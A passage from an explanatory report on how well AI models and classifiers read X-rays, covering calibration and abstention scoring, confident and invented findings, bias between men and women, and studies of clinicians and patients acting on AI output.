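Model B would score much higher on the benchmark, but it misses four more people who could die. If a missed tension pneumothorax does *w* times as much harm as a missed old fracture, model A does less harm when *w* + 40 < 5*w* + 10, or *w* > 7.5. We can choose model A without knowing *w* exactly, because it is obviously much higher than 7.5.

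Other cases are less clear. An old rib fracture in an infant can be a sign of abuse, so missing it could be very serious. A missed lung nodule might be a harmless scar or an early cancer. Testers could ask clinicians to set the weights, but they would disagree, and a single weighted score would hide this. It is simpler to report the misses for each dangerous finding separately and set a minimum standard for each, as some supporters of filtering propose.

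### When a model should decline to answer

A model's mistakes do less damage if it can identify doubtful readings and pass them to a human. This depends partly on calibration, which means that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Scale Labs, which runs a leaderboard for a very hard general exam, gives the example of a model that is right 50% of the time when it states 50% confidence. The models it first tested were far from this, with accuracy below 10% and calibration errors above 80%.

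The other ability is telling correct readings from incorrect ones. A model that reported 70% confidence on every X-ray and was right on 70% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help decide which X-rays a radiologist should check.

RadLE 2.0 (2026), the 200-case successor to RadLE, scores models on both their diagnoses and their confidence. According to The Decoder, its developers at the CRASH Lab of Ashoka University in India asked 16 models to rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and let them answer "I don't know". A correct answer with high confidence earns 10 points, a wrong one with high confidence loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero. Out of a maximum of 2,000 points, a panel of radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model scored 758.

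Different models led on different measures. Claude Fable 5 led on points, with 758, while Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led on an index of how well models hand cases over, which combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it handles alone and how well it passes on the uncertain ones. Someone choosing by accuracy alone would have picked Gemini, even though it did not lead on the other two measures.

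Two models can still earn the same points total with very different numbers of confident mistakes. For example, if both answer only with full confidence, one could get 138 cases right and 62 wrong, while the other gets 100 right and 24 wrong and responds "I don't know" to the other 76. Both would score 760, roughly what Claude Fable 5 scored, but the second would be much safer in a hospital where radiologists pick up the unanswered cases.

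### How the scoring rule changes the best strategy

Let *P* be the chance that a model's answer is right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs *k* points, the average result of answering is *P* − *k*(1 − *P*). Answering beats a score of zero only when:

*P* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, then *k* = 1 and answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. On an ordinary benchmark *k* = 0, so even a wild guess can raise the score and none can lower it. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) argues that leading medical benchmarks don't account for whether a model should have withheld its answer. On RadLE 2.0, the lab found that several models would have scored much better if they had guessed less. This was especially true of open-weight models and those with medical training, which tried to answer nearly every case.

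The 50% threshold is far too low for dangerous findings. If wrongly ruling out a tension pneumothorax does 100 times as much harm as correctly ruling one out does good, a model should rule one out only when its confidence is above 99%.

The right threshold also depends on who reads the X-ray if the model doesn't answer. A score of zero for "I don't know" suits a clinic where nobody else can read it, since the patient is left no better or worse off. In a hospital, the case goes to a radiologist. If that radiologist would be right 95% of the time, referring the case is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 points when *k* = 1. The model should then answer only if it is more than 95% sure, or somewhat less if radiologists are very short of time.

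Equal gains and losses can also encourage overconfidence. Suppose a model gains *s* points for a right answer and loses *s* points for a wrong one, and *s* rises with the confidence it states. If its probability of being right is *P*, its average score is *s*(2*P* − 1). When *P* is above 50%, this score is highest when *s* is as large as possible, so a model that was 55% sure would do best by claiming to be certain. The Decoder explains the RadLE rule only for answers given with high confidence, and the lab may well score the middle levels in a way that avoids this problem.

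A logarithmic scoring rule avoids this problem. The model states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1 and scores log *c* if it is right and log(1 − *c*) if it is wrong. If it has a probability *P* of being right, its average score is *P* log *c* + (1 − *P*) log(1 − *c*), which is highest when *c* = *P*. With natural logarithms, a model with a 60% chance of being right would average −0.67 by stating 60% and −1.85 by stating 99%. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* used rewards based on this rule to train ConRad, a system that attaches confidence scores to X-ray reports. Calibration improved substantially, and the scores for whole reports agreed well with clinicians' judgments. A radiologist could use such scores to check the doubtful statements first.

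### Whether models know when they are wrong

Giving a model the option to decline doesn't always make it do so when it should. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues took multiple-choice medical questions, removed the correct option and added "I abstain". Leading models still rarely abstained, even when the choice was framed as having clinical consequences. Exam questions with no right answer are artificial, and models' training data includes many exams in which one option is always correct. But a patient's question can also have no right answer available, for example when the image doesn't show what is wrong.

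Classifiers are easier to control because the developer can build the abstention rule into the software. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a method that works separately for each disease. It calculates the entropy of the classifier's probability, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If the entropy is above a set limit, the case goes to a radiologist. This cut errors by up to a third.

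When a classifier hands high-entropy cases to a radiologist, any reported reduction in its errors needs to come with the share of cases handed over. A classifier that sent a random third of its cases to a radiologist would also make a third fewer errors. The entropy rule also misses confident mistakes, since a classifier that is 99% sure of the wrong answer has very low entropy.

Confident mistakes may be common in general-purpose models. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on simulated patients' questions about written radiology reports and had them rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The models gave 131 answers with clinically significant misinformation. Grok 4 rated its confidence at 8 or more for all of its serious errors, GPT-4o mini for 93.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 61.5%. If a model rates nearly everything 8 or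 higher, this mostly shows that its ratings are useless, rather than that it is especially sure of its errors. Either way, the patient gets no warning. The study involved no images, and two of the three models were already old when it appeared.

Better models won't necessarily fix this. *Model Scaling Diverges Clinical Accuracy and Safety in Radiology* (Yesil, 2026) summarises research in which larger models, longer inputs and more computing power raised average accuracy but also the risk of confident errors that contradict the evidence. If accuracy rose from 70% to 80% while the share of errors made with high confidence doubled from 40% to 80%, total errors would fall from 30 to 20 per 100 cases, but confident errors would rise from 12 to 16.

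The Decoder reports that Meta nearly halved Muse Spark 1.1's rate of made-up answers, because the model declines to answer more often. But Grok 4.5 makes things up more often than its predecessor, even though it answers more questions correctly. A hospital therefore can't assume that an upgrade is safer because it scored higher, and would have to test the new version separately for confident errors.

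### Findings that aren't in the image

The models that described X-rays nobody had sent them also invent findings when they do have an image. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (Von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 180 images from a German university hospital, a third of them radiographs. Two radiologists had chosen one image from each exam that clearly showed the problem. The models gave the most likely diagnosis twice, once from the image alone and once with the patient's age, sex and main complaint added.

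Their diagnoses were right 10.6% of the time without this context and 24.0% with it. Two radiologists also checked the described findings against the images. The model had reported at least one finding that wasn't there in 74.4% of all readings and 73.9% of radiograph readings. Mistakes about the body part or type of scan were much rarer, at 4.6%.

| Model | Radiographs right, image only | Radiographs right, with context | Readings with an invented finding, all scans | Description fits the model's diagnosis, all scans |
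|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 15.0% | 35.0% | 51.7% | 95.6% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 20.0% | 33.3% | 72.8% | 93.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15.0% | 30.0% | 78.3% | 87.8% |
| Google Vision AI | 10.0% | 23.3% | 79.2% | 89.4% |
| Perplexity AI | 15.0% | 16.7% | 82.8% | 74.4% |
| LLaVA-Med | 1.7% | 15.0% | 73.6% | 65.6% |
| LLaVA | 5.0% | 6.7% | 82.5% | 50.6% |

The last column is the most worrying. Radiologists judged whether the described findings would support the stated diagnosis, ignoring whether they were in the image, and the best models nearly always passed. With context, Gemini 2.0 invented findings in 78 of 180 readings, but only 8 of the 180 had a description that didn't support the diagnosis. At least 70 readings must therefore have included invented findings in a description that supported the diagnosis. In one example from von der Stück and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o described a compression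 fracture on a CT scan of a normal spine. A patient who reads only the text can't catch this kind of error, though a radiologist can by looking at the image.

Models seem to invent findings almost as often in easy cases as in difficult ones. Von der Stück and colleagues cite another study in which GPT-4o invented findings or made other false statements in 72% of easy cases and 78% of difficult ones.

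However, the 74.4% figure overlaps heavily with low accuracy, because most wrong diagnoses come with an invented finding. A model that wrongly diagnoses pneumonia, for example, will usually describe a shadow to support it. Asking for "the most likely diagnosis" may also make a model more likely to report an abnormality. Von der Stück and colleagues ran the tests between December 2024 and March 2025, so the results are a poor guide to how often Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2 Astra would invent findings.

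### Differences between men and women

A model that is accurate on average can also work badly for some group of patients. Haupt and colleagues built their chest X-ray test to check for this, with equal numbers of men and women among the patients who had each finding and among those who didn't. The models weren't told the patient's sex.

The clearest differences between men and women were in false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro's specificity for an enlarged heart was 49.3% in men and 40.5% in women. It would therefore wrongly report an enlarged heart in about 507 of every 1,000 men without one, and in about 595 of every 1,000 such women. Claude Opus 4.5 had a similar gap for fluid in the lungs, with a specificity of 49.9% in men and 42.4% in women. The differences showed no consistent pattern for fluid around the lungs, and Haupt and colleagues call them modest overall.

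This is fairly weak evidence of bias. The study made 27 comparisons between men and women (three models, three findings and three measures), and one or two of them would look this clear by chance alone. But each group had only 375 patients with a finding and 375 without, so the study could easily have missed a real gap of five points. A benchmark of 100 X-rays, like each half of the RSNA set, is far too small to detect one.

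Telling a model more about the patient might not help. When Shin and colleagues repeated their questions with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance status added, the odds of an inadequate answer rose by 11%, although the increase was barely distinguishable from chance.

### Radiologists make mistakes too

Supporters of provisional use can reply that all of this also applies to radiologists, who miss things (15% of Mayo Clinic reports had errors) and can be just as overconfident.

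Results are much worse on difficult cases. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Guetta, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital in which professionals gave the right diagnosis on hard X-rays only about 37% of the time, while their confidence stayed at around 80%. One of the researchers attributed this to a human limitation, not a lack of professionalism, but RadLE 2.0 penalises models for the same fault.

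Many people who read X-rays aren't radiologists. In a 2015 survey reported in AuntMinnie's *Study casts fresh doubt on chest x-ray proficiency*, general practitioners and senior medical students in Tehran correctly diagnosed an average of 3.57 out of 10 chest X-rays. Only 15% recognised the normal X-ray, so they raised false alarms as well as missing disease. But training can matter more than a medical degree. In *Chest x-ray interpretation*, radiographers trained in writing reports scored 0.828 for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 0.788 for consultant radiologists. A clinic without a radiologist might therefore do better to train a radiographer than to rely on a chatbot.

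These figures are a good reason not to expect a model to be perfect. They don't show that any model is safe enough, because none of these people read the same X-rays as the models. Haupt and colleagues quote an earlier study in which radiologists had AUCs of 0.888 for an enlarged heart and 0.900 for fluid around the lungs, close to GPT-5.4's 0.859 and 0.883. They warn against comparing these directly, since the images, labels and reference standard were different. The similar AUCs can also mislead because GPT-5.4's actual answers caught only 29% of the enlarged hearts and 42% of the cases with fluid.

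A test on consecutive X-rays from an ordinary hospital would make the comparison of accuracy fair. To assess safety, the test would also have to let both the model and the human readers express doubt or refer a case to someone else, record how confident they were, and count dangerous errors separately from trivial ones. Kohane's standard of comparing AI with the care patients actually get would often mean testing the model against tired junior doctors at night rather than radiologists.

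Equal error rates wouldn't make a model and a radiologist equally safe, because their errors may spread differently. If two radiologists each miss 10% of cases and their misses are unrelated, they will both miss only 1%. Their misses are actually partly related, since some cases are hard for everyone, but a second reader still helps. The same model may repeat its mistake when asked again, and a fault in a popular model could affect thousands of patients before anyone noticed. A model used as a second reader could be valuable even if it made more mistakes than the radiologist, as long as it made different ones. Testers would therefore need to publish which cases each reader got wrong, not just how many.

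## What happens when clinicians and patients act on the output

A reading affects a patient only when somebody acts on it, and people don't simply adopt whatever a model suggests. They reject some correct suggestions, accept some wrong ones, and leave out details that the model needed. Suppose a model's suggestion is right in a share *m* of cases. Let *k* be the share of those cases in which the person also ends up with the right answer, and *r* the share of the other cases in which the person gets it right despite the wrong suggestion. The person's accuracy is then:

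*m* × *k* + (1 − *m*) × *r*

A benchmark estimates only how often the model is right. The accuracy of a doctor using the model also depends on how often the doctor reaches the right answer when the model is right and when it is wrong. Say a doctor who is right 70% of the time alone starts using a model that is right 80% of the time. If the doctor is then right in 90% of the cases the model gets right and 50% of the cases it gets wrong, the doctor's accuracy rises to 82%, which is higher than either achieves alone. If those figures are 80% and 25%, the doctor's accuracy falls to 69%, slightly lower than without the model.

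### Good explanations for wrong answers

A team led by Jiyoung Song at Seoul National University Hospital studied when readers accept a language model's suggestions, as AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports. Ten readers evaluated 100 chest cases, some X-rays and others CT, MRI or PET scans. In the high-accuracy setup, GPT-5 received the clinical details and a radiologist's written description of the images, and got 76% of the diagnoses right. In the low-accuracy setup, GPT-4o received the clinical details and the images, and got 27% right.

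The model also explained each suggestion, and the team rated the explanations. Better explanations made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion but more likely to accept a wrong one, multiplying the odds of accepting it by 1.71. A reader with a 40% chance of accepting a wrong suggestion would then have about a 53% chance. In one case, the model mistook a benign-sounding tumour of the lung lining for a sarcoma and gave an explanation rated 4 out of 5. Four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. In another case, three of five readers first chose the wrong diagnosis, and all three switched to the right one, a fungal infection, after reading an excellent explanation.

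Expertise lowered the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54), which would reduce a 40% chance of accepting one to about 26%. Readers also worked better with the model when its confidence was high, but that is useful only if confidence tracks accuracy, and for general-purpose models it often doesn't.

A patient could not expect the 76% score, because a radiologist had already looked at the image and described it. The two setups also used different models, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the written descriptions.

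Less experienced readers may benefit most from correct suggestions. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* describes this pattern for GPT-4.1 and brain MRI. If it also holds for radiographs, the readers who benefit most from a good model are also the worst at catching its mistakes.

### Why 227 radiologists gained nothing on average

The much larger experiments in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) produced the Collab-CXR dataset. In them, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI's predictions, or with both. Some read each patient's X-ray only once, while others read the same X-rays under different conditions, in one design at least two weeks apart.

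The AI was a classifier that gave a probability for each finding, not a language model. Measured against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, it had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Perfectly combining its predictions with a radiologist's own would have given an AUC of 0.88.

The participants didn't get that benefit. With the AI's help, their estimates moved 18% closer to the classifier's, but the participants were no more accurate on average and took about 4% longer. The clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%.

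The average conceals two opposite effects. Radiologists did better when the classifier was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when it was unsure. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist combines the two sources of evidence:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(weight of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

An ideal radiologist would weight the AI's evidence and their own equally (*b* = *d* = 1), and would count only what the AI adds to their own reading. The real radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own (*b* was less than *d*), and they treated it as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same X-ray.

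For example, suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The classifier has reacted to the same shadow. Taken alone, its prediction would multiply the odds by 3, but it adds so little to what the radiologist already knows that the correct multiplier is 1.2. The odds should therefore be 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 to 1, or 64%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice gets 4.5 to 1, or 82%. One who also gives the prediction only half the weight it would deserve alone (*b* = 0.5) gets 72%, which is still too high. So a radiologist can trust the AI too little in general and still be less accurate after seeing a particular prediction.

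Lack of instruction is an unlikely explanation. Participants saw the classifier's track record and 50 example cases, and had to pass a comprehension test. Only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought the classifier was inaccurate.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. This challenges the assumption that a human check makes a tool safe. But it doesn't justify letting a chatbot read X-rays alone, because the proposal relies on the classifier's probabilities to decide which cases the AI can handle. The main analysis also covered only two broad findings, and a rare, dangerous finding could call for a different division of labour.

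AI help may also change the care that follows a reading. Patel's *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography*, a reanalysis of the same data, found that radiologists were more likely to recommend treatment or follow-up with the AI than with the clinical history alone. Some of the additional recommendations may have caught disease, but others would lead to unnecessary tests.

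It is unclear how far expertise protects readers in general. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of their data in which neither a radiologist's background nor unaided accuracy predicted who would benefit from the AI. One possible reason this differs from the Korean result is that the classifier gave only numbers, so experts had no persuasive argument to see through.

Commercial classifiers have produced similarly modest results. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a prospective study of four of them. Some radiologists read each X-ray 6 to 17 seconds faster, but accuracy didn't improve and false positives increased.

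### Checking a draft instead of writing a report

When a model drafts the report, the radiologist's job changes from writing to checking. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) studied this in live care at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in Illinois. The hospital system's own researchers built and evaluated the model, so they had a stake in the result. The model drafts reports on X-rays of any part of the body, using the current images, an earlier imaging study and the reason for the examination. The draft appears in the radiologist's usual software within seconds, and the radiologist edits and signs it.

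Radiologists used drafts for 11,980 X-ray studies between November 2023 and April 2024. Huang and colleagues compared these with the same number of studies that the same radiologists had reported just before they started using the model:

| | Before the model | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per report | 189.2 seconds | 159.8 seconds |
| Reports later corrected or extended | 16 (0.13%) | 17 (0.14%) |

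Radiologists who used the model's drafts saved about 29 seconds, or 15.5%, with an uncertainty range of roughly 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists who didn't use the model showed no change over the period, so a general speed-up at the hospitals probably doesn't explain the saving. But radiologists chose the template themselves instead of being randomly assigned drafts, and they may have used it more for simple X-rays.

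The radiologists also edited the drafts, making about 31 word changes per 100 words in a typical chest draft and 63 in a typical draft on another body part. Some of these changes were presumably stylistic, but they suggest that the radiologists weren't just signing drafts without checking them.

Other radiologists then reviewed 800 reports, half of them written with a draft, without knowing which were which. They found no difference in clinical accuracy. This makes a large drop in quality unlikely, but they could have missed a smaller one. Reviewers would need about 2,700 reports in each group to reliably detect a rise in serious errors from, say, 3.3% to 4.8%. The number of corrected reports is an even weaker measure, because somebody has to notice a mistake before correcting it. Reviewers at the Mayo Clinic found errors in about 15% of original reports, over 100 times the correction rate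 at Northwestern.

Users' impressions can differ a lot from the measurements. Samir Abboud, a Northwestern radiologist and co-author of the study, said the tool had "doubled our efficiency" (Freeman, 2025, *Generative AI speeds medical image analysis without impacting accuracy*). Abboud may have gained more than most, but the average gain was much smaller than that. The savings could be larger for scans that take longer to report. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* describes a follow-up at Northwestern in which drafts saved an estimated 5.7 minutes per CT report, again with no difference in later corrections.

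Huang and colleagues also ran a silent trial of software that searched the drafts for an unexpected pneumothorax needing urgent attention. Among 97,651 X-rays, it raised 78 flags, 56 of them for a real pneumothorax. It caught 24 of the 33 cases that met the team's criteria and had led a radiologist to call the treating doctors. Flags were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, compared with 24.5 minutes for the radiologists' calls.

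A preliminary reading missed one patient's large pneumothorax, and the patient went home from the emergency department. The hospital called the patient back six hours later. An alert might have prevented this, but clinicians never saw the flags, so the trial did not show that any patient benefited.

The newest results come from Aidoc, the company that makes First Read. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) carries its announcement of 30 November, which covers more than 20,000 chest X-ray and CT cases. Specialist radiologists rated the reports without knowing which ones their colleagues had written with First Read:

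| | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: reviewer agreed with the report | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Chest X-rays: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| CT: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 4.4% | 2.4% |

According to the announcement, important discrepancies in chest X-ray reports fell by 31%, or 15 per 1,000 reports. That would be an improvement in quality as well as speed. However, the results are preliminary and come from the company that hopes to sell the tool. Blinding the reviewers prevents them from favouring the tool, but doesn't make the two sets of cases equally difficult. If radiologists or hospitals chose when to use First Read, easier cases could account for some of the difference.

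First Read and the Northwestern model are both specialised tools, and a radiologist looked at every image before signing the report. The results are therefore evidence about radiologists working with such tools. They don't show what would happen if the drafts went straight to patients or if ChatGPT replaced the specialised tool.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

The randomised trial that Raman and colleagues reanalysed is the best evidence on what happens when the user has no medical training. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave each of 1,298 British adults one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama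 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. The trial included no X-rays or other images.

The reanalysis already showed that the models alone scored about 95% at naming relevant conditions, while the people using them scored 34%. The gap was smaller for choosing the right course of action, where the models scored 56.3% and the people using them less than 44.2%. Participants with a chatbot were no better than the control group at deciding what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

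Transcripts of the conversations show where the information got lost:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Part of the loss happened because participants didn't tell the models enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message left out important information. Participants also left out relevant conditions when they wrote their final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in at least 65.7% of conversations, but participants named one in less than 34.5% of their answers, so in at least 31 of every 100 cases the participant saw a relevant condition and didn't include it.

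Participants had some excuse for this, because the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average and only 34% of the suggestions were right. Picking the right one takes the knowledge that people consult a chatbot to get. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

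Neither benchmarks nor simulations predicted these failures. Even when models scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions, their users sometimes succeeded less than 20% of the time. When Bean and colleagues had language models play the patients, these simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did best on different scenarios than real people did.

The trial has limits even as evidence about text. Its models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions and give clearer advice. The participants were paid volunteers who imagined being ill, and people who are actually ill might try harder. But better exam scores alone are a poor reason to expect the problem to disappear, because the 2024 models already answered most questions correctly.

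### Patients with their own scans

Patients often have to interpret their results alone. Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026) cites research in which patients opened 44% of radiology reports before the doctor who ordered the scan did. It also describes how Morris Panner, president of the imaging software company Intelerad, gave a chatbot the results of a personal scan and was told that things looked generally fine, with a question or two to raise with a doctor.

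Some evidence suggests that AI can help patients understand written reports. In a University of California, San Francisco study described in RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports*, ChatGPT simplified three lung cancer screening reports and a radiologist checked the results. The 1,815 respondents said they understood the simplified versions better and felt less anxious. They were also more willing to wait for a scheduled appointment instead of calling their doctor the same day.

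The participants were volunteers imagining themselves as patients. They always read the original report first, so some of the improvement may have come from reading about the same findings twice. Lower anxiety is a benefit only when the summary is accurate. A radiologist made sure the summaries in this study were accurate, but nobody checks a chatbot's answer when a patient asks it at home.

The evidence on patients who upload the X-ray itself is much weaker and consists mostly of individual stories, like those of Grok's users. A story about a misread clavicle documents an error, but it documents harm only if it also shows that the person acted on the reading, for example by skipping an appointment, and was worse off as a result. Likewise, a user's praise for a correct reading doesn't establish a benefit unless the reading led to earlier or better care.

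Asking a model about the same image repeatedly is one likely source of harm. *Large Language Models Perform at Chance Level*, a study of children's chest X-rays, found that general-purpose models often changed their answers when given the same image again, and warns that users might keep asking until they get the diagnosis they already believe in. Suppose a model wrongly calls a diseased lung normal 30% of the time, and each attempt is independent. A worried parent who asks up to three times and stops at the first "normal" has a 1 − 0.7³ = 66% chance of false reassurance. Real attempts are partly related, so the chance would be lower, but still higher than the 30% measured by a benchmark that tests each image once.

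Researchers could test this without risk to patients by repeating Bean and colleagues' trial with stored radiographs. Volunteers would get an X-ray and a short history and, using a chatbot, a radiologist's report or neither, decide whether and how soon to seek care. Some of the X-rays should be ones the chatbot misreads, since untrained users are most at risk when the answer is wrong.

### Loss of skill

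Clinicians can supervise an AI only as long as they can still do the task themselves. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of lost skill at four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopy. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous polyp in 28.4% of procedures before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards.

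The study was an observational comparison of two periods, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some or all of the drop. Colonoscopy is also a live procedure, very different from reading a still image. But radiologists who mostly check drafts could plausibly lose skill in the same way, and trainees might never develop it.

### From supervised tools to a chatbot used alone

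Studies of supervised drafting provide little evidence about unsupervised use, because they tested the system together with a radiologist who also looked at the image. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, distinguishes autonomous generation, in which the system produces the report before any human evaluates it, from supervised drafting, in which clinicians work with the text as they write. A patient can't correct a draft by looking at the X-ray, so any error in the reading carries through to the decision unless a clinician intervenes.

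The trial by Bean and colleagues is closer to home use, but an X-ray changes the task. The image carries information that the patient doesn't have to put into words, which might reduce the losses at the start of the conversation, but the patient may unknowingly upload a poor photograph or the wrong view. The control group would also differ, because people can look up a headache online but can't easily look up their own X-ray, so without a chatbot they would usually wait for the report. The trial is therefore a good reason to doubt that a model's accuracy carries over to its users, but it doesn't show how large the loss would be for radiographs, or whether patients would do worse than without a chatbot.

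The results for radiologists apply better to clinicians who use a general-purpose model for a second opinion, since both can look at the image. But the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments gained nothing on average, even with a classifier that had a known track record. A junior doctor with a chatbot has less expertise, a less reliable tool and a fluent explanation for every answer. The Korean study suggests this combination is bad when the model is wrong. Forming an opinion before asking the model might help, because the doctor would notice a disagreement, but would still need a radiologist to settle it.
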